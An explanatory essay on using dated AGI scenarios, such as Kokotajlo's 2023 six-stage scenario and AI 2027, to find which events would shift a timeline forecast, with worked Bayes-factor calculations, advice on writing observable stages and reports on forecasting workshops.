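# Using a dated AGI scenario to find what would change a timeline forecast

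## What a dated scenario adds to a timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of capability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though authors define it differently. Forecasters usually give a single year or a probability spread over many years. A dated scenario is a specific story of how the world reaches that level, with a date for each stage. Some forecasters use these scenarios to find out what their estimates depend on. They suppose that the first stage has happened, re-estimate how likely AGI is by a given year, and do the same for each later stage.

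### The disagreement of 2023

The practice developed in *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation between Habryka, Cotra and colleagues in November 2023. Oliver Habryka, the host, had asked three people when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on such questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the AI company OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen within that time. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave a median of 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

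Kokotajlo and Cotra began from the same kind of model, in which the main unknown is how much computing power AGI requires and when that much will be available. Cotra thought that language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and failed too easily on odd inputs. Kokotajlo answered that models were improving on both counts and that the second weakness mattered little. Cotra thought both weaknesses could be overcome, but that this would take more scale and tinkering than he allowed for. After several rounds Kokotajlo wrote that "we agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra thought this was basically right. They could say whether a consideration shortened or lengthened the timeline, but could not show by how many years.

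Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and find that a model like theirs had captured all or most of what mattered. If he assumed such a model was right, his date was close to Cotra's, but if it was importantly wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and his dates moved much later. A position like this is hard to argue against because he already gives the opposing model half of his probability and keeps the rest for considerations nobody has thought of.

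Larger groups have had the same problem. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI governance, describes a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) debated existential risks for months. They exchanged millions of words, but their estimates on the AI risk questions did not converge.

An exchange with Erdil about transfer went better. Transfer is the ability to carry skills from one setting into a very different one, and Erdil did not expect AI systems to acquire it soon. Cotra asked him to suppose that developers train an AI on platform games and visual novels, then give it a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never seen, and it plays decently after about an hour. She asked what would happen to his timeline if he saw this in 2025. He replied that he would probably move substantially towards agreeing with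 her. By turning a general doubt about transfer into an event with a date, Cotra had found a crux, which is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's credence in the outcome.

Kokotajlo had already proposed a systematic way to look for such events. He would describe AGI arriving by a very early date, such as December 2024 or 2026, and the group would discuss which parts of the story were least likely. He treated these as roughly the parts that "would cause the biggest updates to us if we observed them happening". Cotra doubted that this would resolve their disagreement, because she suspected she would find the story plausible and just give it a probability two to five times smaller than his.

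The version that Kokotajlo posted near the end of the session had six stages, running from a better model than GPT-4 in early 2024 to superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026. He asked each participant for their credence in "AGI by 2027" at every stage. The large changes in credence came at different stages for different participants, a difference that had not emerged in three hours of argument.

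Kokotajlo later explained that his median prediction had been 2027, about a year later than in the scenario, which he had written as a thought experiment to draw out how people would update. Participants can take part in this exercise without believing the scenario, as long as they can imagine reaching a given stage and say what they would then think.

### Credence, odds and bits

Comparing those answers takes a little arithmetic. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. A *conditional probability* is the probability that one claim is true if another is. Here H is the outcome, AGI by a given year, and S is a stage of the scenario. A forecaster who says how likely they would consider H after seeing S is stating P(H | S), the probability of H given S.

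Percentages are a poor scale for measuring the movement. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point, but the first takes much stronger evidence. *Odds* behave better. They are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *Bayes factor* of an observation is the number by which it multiplies the odds of the outcome:

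Bayes factor = P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% credence that AGI will arrive by a given year. They think a stage in the scenario has an 80% chance of happening if AGI is on track to arrive by then, and a 20% chance if it is not. The Bayes factor is 80/20, or 4. Seeing the stage raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a credence of 50%. A *bit* is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds, so a factor of 4 is 2 bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor.

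In the dialogue, Cotra put about 25% on Kokotajlo's picture of the next few years, or something faster, where he put 50%, and she called the difference "literally one bit of evidence". It is slightly more than that, because going from 25% to 50% moves the odds from 1 to 3 to even, a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits. Doubling a probability comes close to doubling the odds only when the probability is small. She added that people can easily come across evidence of that size but struggle to settle its exact strength by argument, and this still holds after the correction. A scenario makes that argument more specific without settling it, because each person has to say at which stage they would count the evidence and how much weight they would give it.

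Kokotajlo roughly equates the unlikely parts of a story with the informative ones. Under the formula, this holds for stages that any route to AGI by the given date would almost certainly pass through. P(S | H) is then close to 1, so the less likely the stage is if AGI is not coming, the larger the Bayes factor. But a detailed story also has to include unlikely events that have little to do with the outcome. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this type, has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 US presidential election. Kokotajlo, its lead author, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that nobody knew who would win and that his team had used its best guess. If a Vance victory is about as likely with AGI as without it, the Bayes factor is about 1 and the event provides almost no bits of evidence, however surprising it is.

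### From a blog post to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had been writing dated stories for some time before the dialogue. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) covers 2022 to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way year by year. He argued that authors tend to write stories backwards from an ending they have already chosen, whereas reality runs forwards. The "tales of doom" by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano were close to what he wanted, but they had no dates, durations or numbers.

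The post came out of a workshop on "vignettes", short stories about the future of AI. Kokotajlo told Sun that some participants invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035, while others, including him, started from the present and attached dates to events. He says most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while a scenario forecast is an attempt to guess what will happen.

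In 2021 Kokotajlo invited readers to write rival stories. The 2023 dialogue added the request for a credence at each stage, and a 2024 workshop combined the two. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes how participants wrote five-stage scenarios ending in artificial superintelligence (an AI significantly better than the best humans at every cognitive task). They then told one another what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen someone else's scenario come true up to a given stage.

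Kokotajlo and others have run versions of the exercise several times since. The evidence that it helps is thin and comes only from participants' reports. Kokotajlo says they found it valuable but got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion, and later sessions were mostly writing. One reader who reviewed the dialogue about a year after it appeared had also heard that participants valued the exercise, but was not sure how much anyone had changed their mind.

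*AI 2027* followed in April 2025, from the AI Futures Project, a group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence exists by early 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice of a story in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that many people had made claims about what could happen, but few had worked out what it would look like. A concrete story gives others a place to start, because they can point to an event and say whether they think it would happen. He also hoped that a story would reach a wider audience than an abstract argument, though that has no bearing on the quality of the forecast.

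The year in the title is Kokotajlo's *mode*, or single most likely date, for the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI), rather than the team's median. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They kept the story in 2027 because his mode had not changed and because changing the year would have been annoying. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

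A long tail of late dates makes a forecaster's median later than the mode. In 2023, Erdil's median was 40 years, but he gave a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. Kokotajlo's tail was much shorter, but it still put his mode a year before his median. An author who sets a story at a mode earlier than the median should expect events to run later than the story more often than not, even if every probability behind it is sound.

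### What the dates are for

If two people each write a dated scenario, even one only a page long, they can compare them and find where they diverge. Kokotajlo gave Sun the example of two stories that match for three years, after which one has an intelligence explosion and the other has a gradual transformation of the economy. The two writers then know what they disagree about and roughly when events will start to fit one scenario better than the other.

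For this to work they must be able to tell whether a stage has happened, and the scenario of 2023 was weak here. One participant objected that its stages were too vague to adjudicate in practice, and Kokotajlo agreed, calling it hastily written. Some of the vagueness can be removed by stating stages in measured quantities. A common one is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports it for a success rate of 50%. Kokotajlo has pointed out a catch in that figure: a 50% horizon of one day means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day, which is less than doing a day's work as well as a professional. (The "horizon length" that the participants discuss in the 2023 dialogue is a different idea. It refers to how long a task takes to give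 feedback to a system in training.)

A single dated story suits short timelines better than long ones. Erdil sketched a median world for Habryka and colleagues in which AI companies earn around $30 billion a year after a decade and the economy has not been transformed. He warned that he was too uncertain, especially about the date of AGI, for this sketch to represent the range of futures he considered plausible. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300, Erdil answered that his median expressed the betting odds he would accept on intuition. A sceptic in this position can still respond to someone else's near-term story, so a group with very different medians has a practical reason to work from a near-term scenario. Its dates also arrive soon enough to be useful.

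### The difference from scenario planning

"Scenario" has an older meaning in strategy work that is easy to confuse with a dated scenario. Convergence Analysis defines scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies under uncertainty by testing them against several plausible futures. The planner picks a few important, uncertain features of the world, gives each a small number of possible values, and combines them. For example, three values for the arrival of AGI (business as usual, about 20 years, about 5 years) and three for how hard it is to make AI safe give nine futures. A government might then ask which of its policies would work in most of them.

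CFG, a think tank, has published a set of this kind, with five futures for advanced AI that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. In one, "The Plateau", a shortage of data slows progress. In a survey of earlier work, CFG lists the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. By contrast, it describes Kokotajlo's 2021 post as a single detailed story.

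Scenario planners often date their futures too, but they usually attach no probabilities to them. Their sets of futures are meant to prepare someone, so a future that fails to occur does not count against the set. The use that began with the 2023 dialogue takes one story and produces a list of conditional probabilities, P(H | S) for each stage. When a stage fails to arrive on time, anyone who gave such probabilities has a reason to change their forecast.

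Some stories belong to neither group. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes what governments should do, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that it is not a prediction. If its events don't happen on the dates it gives, that is no evidence about when he expects AGI.

Convergence Analysis regards planning and forecasting as complementary. The ideal strategy would work in every future, but most strategies work in only some, so planners have to judge which futures are more likely.

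## Writing the scenario

Writing a dated scenario can take from an hour to most of a year. *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, a template for a simplified workshop that ran in late 2024, allows 75 minutes. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that his 2021 post took roughly two months of half-time work and *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. The steps are much the same at any scale. The author chooses and defines the outcome, sets an end date, writes forward one stage at a time, dates each stage, adds signs that other people can observe, and revises until the parts are consistent.

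### The outcome and its definition

The 2023 dialogue opened with a fairly exact question: when could AI replace 99% of current fully remote jobs? The scenario near the end of the dialogue finished with superintelligent AGI "by whatever definition is your favorite". Two participants could therefore give different credences because they disagreed about the future or because they had different endings in mind. Erdil told Habryka and colleagues that in his median world, AI meets some of the usual criteria for AGI without meeting others. For example, an AI might pass for a human in casual conversation and still be unable to do an ordinary job.

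The deadline was also ambiguous, because "AGI by 2027" can mean by the start of the year or by the end of it. The participants were looking only about three years ahead, so an extra year matters a lot.

In the later template, the organisers suggest defining AGI as a system that is as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, and faster and cheaper than human labour. This is a higher bar than replacing 99% of remote jobs, so an author who switches from the remote-jobs definition to this one should usually choose a later date.

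The definition also has to separate what AI can do from what people use it for. In a comment on the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, Kokotajlo distinguished a world where AI could do 99% of the tasks of 2023 from one where it was already doing them. He expected the second to come later. A more precise outcome for his scenario might read: "By 31 December 2026, AI systems can do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in November 2023, at no more than the cost of a human worker." This would give people the same claim to assess, though they could still disagree about whether it had come true.

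### A best guess or an early date

An author can write the future they expect or choose a date they consider early. The organisers ask for a "genuine best guess" in their template. Kokotajlo deliberately made his 2023 scenario early, but one reader, reviewing the dialogue of Habryka and colleagues about a year later, could not tell whether he had meant it as his main expectation or as something like a 25th-percentile story, with a one-in-four chance of events moving at least that fast. A sentence at the top of the scenario saying which he meant would have settled this.

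A best guess works better for authors who want to examine their own views, because they have to defend every step as something they expect. An early story suits a group whose members have very different medians, but an author who has committed to AGI by 2026 has to work partly backwards from that ending, which Kokotajlo had criticised most stories for doing. The result describes what would have to happen for AGI to arrive by then, and the author may think several of the steps unlikely.

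It helps to settle the date before drafting. Lifland told AXRP that his team could adjust the computing figures in *AI 2027* without much effect on the story, but that moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The team finished its detailed timeline forecasts late in the project, so the forecasts mostly explained dates already in the draft. An author can avoid this by first writing down a rough probability for each year, then choosing the end date from those numbers.

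### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo's 2021 method of writing a story year by year makes later events depend on earlier ones. In his story, developers build a large pre-trained model into a bigger system and train the whole system on games, and in 2025 AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026 companies use the same technology to make assistants that do serious economic work. A reader who doubts the 2026 prediction can work out whether they doubt the training technique or its use outside games.

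The method also shows authors what they don't know. Kokotajlo wrote that he constantly had to ask what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He often could think of nothing better than an event he found implausible, so he kept it. Authors should mark such events. Otherwise, a participant who calls one unlikely may seem to disagree with the author when the author also thinks it unlikely.

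Some ideas came to him only because he was writing year by year. He told Sun that once chatbots were common in his story, people would ask them about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality.

*AI 2027* was written in the same direction on a larger scale. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, or wargames, in which players play governments, companies and other actors. Kokotajlo told Sun that when the draft reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team would stop writing, run several games, and use what happened for ideas. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but decided to write their own.

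In one game, players had their superhuman AI systems build reliable lie detectors, which made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce because each side could question the other's leaders about violations. The detectors also led to a coup and a countercoup after the president began testing officials for loyalty. Kokotajlo calls this perhaps his favourite example of something the team had not thought of before. But it concerns what people do with superhuman AI once it exists, so the wargames are probably the easiest part of this process to leave out for an author who only wants to know when AGI arrives.

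### How much detail to include

Each specific claim makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, but without specific claims readers have little to disagree with. Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed to make the scenario as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the most important points, such as when AI would automate all human work, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Elsewhere they often had to choose among many unlikely options. For instance, they did not know what goals an advanced AI would have, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one that seemed most likely, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

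Choosing the most likely event every time has a drawback, because it produces a story in which too little happens. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any one month the best guess is that it won't happen, so an author who goes month by month always leaves it out. If the months are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in two years is

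1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

The event is therefore slightly more likely than not to occur at some point, although it is unlikely in any given month. If there are several such events, a realistic story should include some of them. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few, but he understood why an author might leave them out, since critics can correctly say that each one is very unlikely.

The writer of a scenario can first decide how many surprises the period should contain and then choose particular ones. Some should slow AI down, because if every surprise speeds it up, the end date will be too early even if each surprise is reasonable by itself.

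### Dates and the number of stages

Kokotajlo spaced the six stages of his 2023 scenario exactly six months apart. This is easy to follow, but it implies that each step takes as long as the last, and he gave no argument for that. *AI 2027* had more basis for its spacing. According to Lifland, the team's separate forecast of how fast AI research would accelerate helped them decide how far apart to place the automation of coding, the automation of all AI research, and superintelligence.

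*AI 2027* also explains that its forecast is best supported up to the end of 2026, where it relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI systems begin to speed up AI research and the trends become a much weaker guide. The paper says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so one year's progress might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. Yet from January 2027 the story advances a month at a time, instead of several months at a time as before. The dates are finer because more happens in each month, but readers could easily take them as a sign of greater confidence. Giving a range next to each date would prevent this.

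More stages make it easier to find where people disagree, but each one takes time to discuss. In the 2023 scenario, Cotra's credence rose at stage 1, the release of a better model than GPT-4, while Kokotajlo's and Erdil's did not change. Merging stages 1 and 2 would have hidden this difference. Five or six stages are probably enough for an afternoon.

### Making a stage observable

Participants in the 2023 dialogue found the stages hard to judge partly because they omitted important conditions. In stage 3, a new model can play board games and some video games decently on the first try. One participant pointed out to Habryka and colleagues that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about how the model was trained. If it had practised on very similar games, the result would be little evidence of transfer, which was Erdil's main doubt. The stage should have specified which kinds of game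 were absent from the training data.

Stage 5 had a similar problem. The AI is "basically doing all the work by itself" at its parent company, and Erdil took this to include nearly all the work of running an AI lab. Kokotajlo's wording could also mean that the AI did only the machine learning research while humans managed it. Erdil said that on the second reading, he might have changed his forecast only a little between stages 4 and 5, or not at all.

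Numbers help only when readers know what they refer to. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company, the fictional "OpenBrain", has revenue of $35 billion in 2026. Anyone checking that figure must decide which real company to compare it with. A simple rule would be to use the AI developer with the highest revenue that year. The same panel of figures lists global AI capital expenditure as $1 trillion, but defines this as the cost of owning the computing power in use. Companies normally report capital expenditure as the amount they spent in a year, so readers couldn't check the figure directly against company accounts.

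It defines research speed more carefully. The *AI R&D progress multiplier* compares a company's progress on algorithms with what it would have achieved without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week's work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it differs from the productivity of individual researchers. Suppose that half of a project's time is researchers' own work and half is waiting. If AI halves the time the work takes, the project still needs 75% of its original time and goes only 1.33 times as fast. A scenario should therefore make clear whether AI doubles researchers' productivity or doubles the rate of progress.

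### Stage 4 rewritten

In the fourth stage of the 2023 scenario, an AI assistant trains continually on data from its customers, and over some months it learns to do more and more tasks reliably. Many millions of people treat it like a coworker, give it their passwords and let it handle errands. There are also claims that researchers at the leading AI companies have become about twice as productive. Kokotajlo dated the stage to the third quarter of 2025 and had the learning continue into the new year.

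As he worded it, the last part would come true as soon as enough people claimed productivity had doubled, whether or not it had. Measured productivity can differ from what people claim. In the introduction to her interview, Sun mentions a METR study that found the coding tool Cursor decreased developers' productivity.

The table below turns the stage into three conditions, keeping its original dates as far as possible.

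| Part of stage 4 | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people use it as a coworker and assistant | In at least one month before 31 December 2025, 10 million people have one company's AI agent complete a task in their own accounts, such as a purchase or a booking, without approving each step | The company's published usage figures |
| It keeps learning new tasks and does not level off | On the same unpublished set of tasks, the assistant's October 2025 version beats its July version, and its December version beats October's and completes at least half of the tasks that July's failed | Test results from METR |
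| AI researchers are about twice as productive | In a trial at a leading AI company before 31 December 2025, researchers do randomly assigned tasks with and without the assistant, and take at most half as long with it | A trial report from METR |

The thresholds are judgement calls. "Many millions" might mean 5 million or 50 million, and participants only need to agree on a figure before they give their credences. Sources should also have time to publish after the deadline, for instance until 31 March 2026, as long as the event took place before it.

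The second condition leaves out how the assistant learns, because outsiders can observe new abilities much more easily than they can observe training. If someone in the group thinks training on customers' data is the important part, the group can add it as a separate condition and use the company's own statements as the source. That evidence would be weaker, since companies may reveal little about how they train their models.

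Use and ability need separate conditions because use can lag well behind ability. Cotra told Habryka and colleagues that products built on language models had taken until 2023 to reach the level she had naively pictured for 2021. If only the first of the three conditions failed, her experience suggests that slow adoption would be a likely explanation. Total user numbers would be easier to find than counts of completed tasks, but they would include people who only chat with the assistant.

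The group should also decide in advance how to combine the conditions. The simplest rule is that stage 4 arrives on the day the last of the three comes true. If METR never runs the trial, the third condition is unresolved, and treating it as false would confuse a lack of research with a lack of progress. A backup source can help, such as a panel of three judges whom everyone in the group accepts.

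*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint paper from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes combining scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting. Groups that want more help with a dated scenario could do the same, writing the events as a story and putting each condition to a crowd of forecasters as a question.

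Not every sentence in a scenario needs a precise condition. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes scenarios as a way to record qualitative forecasts, along with some questions that have clear answers. Precise conditions are most useful at the stages where people expect to change their minds.

### Revising for consistency

Stages written one after another can conflict. In stage 4 of the 2023 scenario, a rumour spreads that the company will keep its next version from the public so that competitors cannot use it. In stage 5 the company releases that version, though it refuses to help outsiders with machine learning research. The rumour may have been wrong, but a reader asked Kokotajlo in the comments why the company would release the version at all. The answer matters for a timeline forecast because outsiders could observe much less if the model were kept secret.

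Events can also make a draft out of date. Kokotajlo told Sun that in an early version of *AI 2027*, a Californian AI safety bill called SB 1047 became law. The bill did not become law, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI. More than 100 people commented on the draft in the main round of outside feedback, at the end of December 2024. The team then spent a couple of months incorporating the comments and building the website, while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

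It is also useful to find that a branch can't be made to work. For the more hopeful of its two endings, the *AI 2027* team tried to write a story in which making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that nothing they wrote seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to accept. A forecaster who expects AGI late could try the same test by writing out what holds AI back in each year until then. If the delays seem forced, that is some reason to reconsider the date, though the forecaster may have failed to think of the right delays.

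### Workshop formats and their results

The 2024 workshop had three sessions. In the first, participants wrote their five-stage scenarios. In the second, they reviewed, discussed and revised them in groups of three. They were guided by questions about how each stage of a colleague's scenario would change their median date for superintelligence and their probabilities that humanity would lose control of its future and that things would go well. The last session was for free discussion, further revision and feedback.

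These questions add up quickly. A participant who answered all three at every stage of two colleagues' scenarios would have to produce 30 numbers.

The later template has only two parts. Writers get 35 minutes for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for what follows, and the organisers advise allowing longer if possible. The first part has prompts about when AGI arrives, who builds it and how, how far behind their rivals are, and whether anyone steals it. The second covers the automation of AI research, the move to superintelligence, and the effects on world politics. The run-up to AGI is a single block with no intermediate points at which to ask for a credence, so someone interested mainly in timelines would do better to spend most of the session on the first part and divide it into four or five dated stages.

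Nearly all of the 23 people who filled out the survey for the 2024 *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* said it had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland, one of the organisers, thought the workshop was useful mostly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do.

This is weak evidence for the method. The survey covers only those who chose to reply, and people who already wanted to write scenarios were likely to enjoy the workshop. No comparison group spent the same hours reading or arguing about timelines. Above all, the survey measured satisfaction, and participants can enjoy a workshop without their forecasts becoming more accurate. The preference for writing is also hard to interpret, since the number of estimates required may have made the discussion worse.

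Romeo Dean, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, and another organiser ran a different version for AISST, a student AI safety group. Participants read and discussed for two hours, then alternated between silent writing and small-group discussion for four hours. The organisers no longer asked them to estimate the chances of superintelligence and of catastrophe by the end of one another's scenarios. Instead, participants used private Metaculus questions to forecast results on seven benchmarks for 31 January 2025. These included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The organisers thought that dropping the estimates had improved the workshop, but that seven benchmarks were too many for the time available and about three would have been better.

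Their first change may suit a group that mainly wants to practise thinking about the future. But it removes the estimates conditional on someone else's story, which are the most important part for finding out what a timeline forecast depends on. Without them, nobody learns which stages would change whose mind. A group short of time can have everyone answer about one shared scenario, as the participants did in 2023. With five stages and one question, each person then gives six numbers, including a starting credence.

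## Measuring how far each stage moves a forecaster

Kokotajlo asked for credences in "AGI by 2027" at each stage of his 2023 scenario and answered first, followed by Erdil and then Cotra. Habryka and colleagues report the three sets of answers as whole percentages with little explanation, and Kokotajlo called his own a first pass that he was not confident in. Readers have to do some arithmetic and draw on the rest of the conversation to see what the three disagreed about.

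### The six stages and the answers

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 1 (Q1 2024) | A lab releases a bigger and better model than GPT-4. It can read a screenshot and respond with keystrokes and mouse clicks, and it has some new abilities that are not very reliable | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 2 (Q3 2024) | The lab trains this model to be a general-purpose assistant. People leave it running in the background to write and fact-check documents, or to write and debug code | 65% | 12% | 37% |
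| 3 (Q1 2025) | An even bigger model arrives, with more sophisticated software around it. It plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| 4 (Q3 2025) | An assistant keeps learning from its customers' data without levelling off. Many millions of people treat it like a coworker, and there are claims that AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 30% | 75% |
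| 5 (Q1 2026) | The next version refuses to help the public with machine learning research. Leaks indicate that inside its own company it does basically all the work, while humans watch and make suggestions | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| 6 (Q3 2026) | Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each answer assumes that all the earlier stages have happened too. Cotra's 75% at stage 4 is therefore P(H | stages 1 to 4), where H is AGI by 2027.

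The starting credences fit what the participants had said about their timelines. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, which matches his 50%. Cotra had earlier put about 25% on AI being able to replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, which is consistent with her 20% for AGI by 2027. Someone whose starting credence conflicts with their stated timeline is probably answering a different question, so this is worth checking before going further.

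Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability to AGI arriving by 2027 through any route, not to this particular story, which was only a thought experiment.

Kokotajlo's numbers were already on the page when Erdil and Cotra gave theirs, which may have affected their answers. People who see someone else's estimate often move their own towards it. A group can avoid this by having everyone write down their answers privately and then reveal them together.

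### Converting the answers to bits

The number of bits a stage provides follows from the credences before and after it:

bits = log₂(odds after the stage ÷ odds before the stage)

At stage 4, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by 2027 rises from 70% to 90%. His odds go from 70:30, or 2.33, to 90:10, or 9. Dividing 9 by 2.33 gives a Bayes factor of 3.86. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.9, so stage 4 provides 1.9 bits of evidence for him.

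| Stage | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Total, before rounding | 4.2 | 8.2 | 4.7 |

The table stops at stage 5 because stage 6 is the outcome itself. Everyone goes to 100% there, and odds at 100% are infinite.

Measuring these changes in percentage points would give different results. Kokotajlo rises by five points at both stage 3 and stage 5, but stage 5 provides more than three times as many bits. The chance he gives to AGI *not* arriving by 2027 falls from 35% to 30% at stage 3, but halves from 10% to 5% at stage 5. A small change in points can also be a large update when the forecast is near zero. At stage 2, Erdil moves six points and Cotra moves nine, but Erdil doubles his credence and counts the stage as almost twice as much evidence as she does.

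The conversion also magnifies rounding errors near 0% and 100%. Kokotajlo gave all his answers in multiples of five, so his 95% at stage 5 might stand for anything from about 93% to 97%, which corresponds to a range of 0.6 to 1.8 bits. The same two-point uncertainty in his 70% at stage 3 gives a range of only 0.2 to 0.5 bits. With answers this rough, differences of less than about half a bit are not worth interpreting. Erdil's 5.5 bits at stage 5 are well outside this margin, and would still be 4.4 bits if he had answered 90% instead of 95%.

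### What the numbers show about each forecaster

Cotra's evidence is spread over all five stages. She explained that she found the whole scenario plausible in kind, and was mostly unsure whether each stage would take more computing power or more tedious work than Kokotajlo had allowed for. That work included making a product reliable enough for customers and regulators. For someone with this view, each stage that arrives on time removes a little doubt, because it is further evidence that the work is going quickly. Kokotajlo's starting credence in AGI by 2027 was two and a half times hers, which is close to the gap she had predicted for his story.

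Kokotajlo has a clearer peak, at stage 4. A comment he made about a year later suggests why. He expected useful AI assistants to become widespread a year or two before superintelligence. He thought a company that had run a popular, working assistant for two years should be able to build a better version that greatly sped up its own research. He was working on a team at OpenAI that developed new capabilities, and thought the team could go roughly ten times faster if AI could do the job of a remote engineer.

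Cotra doubted that the speed-up would come so soon. She told Habryka and colleagues that a system that seemed to be doing an engineer's work would probably not make research ten times faster at first. The company would have to fit it into its workflow and then change the workflow to suit it. This may be why she still gives a 13% chance of no AGI by 2027 at stage 5, while Kokotajlo gives 5%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil do not move at all at stage 1. A forecaster may not move because they think the stage has nothing to do with the outcome, or because they were already sure it would happen. Both men probably expected a bigger model in early 2024. In Erdil's median world, AI companies scaled up their training runs for another five to ten years without reaching AGI, so one more model fitted his view. You can't tell which explanation is right from forecasters' credences in the outcome, so it helps to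 ask them how likely they think each stage is.

The answers also show whether a stage would bring two people closer together. At the start, Kokotajlo's odds are four times Cotra's, a gap of 2 bits. The gap is 1.2 bits after stage 3, 1.6 after stage 4, and 1.5 after stage 5. So most of their disagreement would remain even if they had watched an AI take over research at a leading company. Stage 4 moves both of them the most, but it widens the gap because it moves Kokotajlo more. A group that wants to settle a disagreement needs stages that move one person much more than another.

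The participants had already found one candidate, the transfer of skills to very different settings. Erdil had said it would move him towards Cotra. According to a summary that all three approved, it would also give Cotra timelines like Kokotajlo's, but Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself. A move from Cotra's 20% to Kokotajlo's 50% would be 2 bits, which is their entire initial gap.

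Stage 3 was the natural place for such an event, but Kokotajlo did not make clear how similar the games were to those in the training data. One reply in the dialogue assumed they were mostly similar, and so treated the stage as only mild evidence of transfer. If Erdil read it the same way, his small update of 0.4 bits reflects the stage's wording as much as his views about transfer.

### Erdil's jump at stage 5

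Two-thirds of Erdil's evidence comes at stage 5, where he goes from 30% to 95%. This surprised another participant, who reasoned that if Erdil's timelines had been several decades long, even research accelerated by AI should surely take something like another decade to reach AGI.

Erdil answered that he had read the stage as describing an AI able to run a whole lab, which would almost certainly be AGI already. If he had read it more narrowly, as an AI that does only the machine learning research, his forecast might hardly have changed.

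On the narrower reading, if Erdil stays at 30%, his total over the first five stages falls from 8.2 bits to 2.7, and no stage before AGI itself would take him above 30%. In the original answers, he and Kokotajlo start 4 bits apart and are both at 95% by stage 5. On the narrower reading, they are 5.5 bits apart at that stage.

Kokotajlo and Erdil therefore agreed at 95% partly because they interpreted the wording of the stage differently. Kokotajlo could be that confident because he expected automated research to lead to AGI within months, while Erdil took the stage to mean that AGI had more or less arrived.

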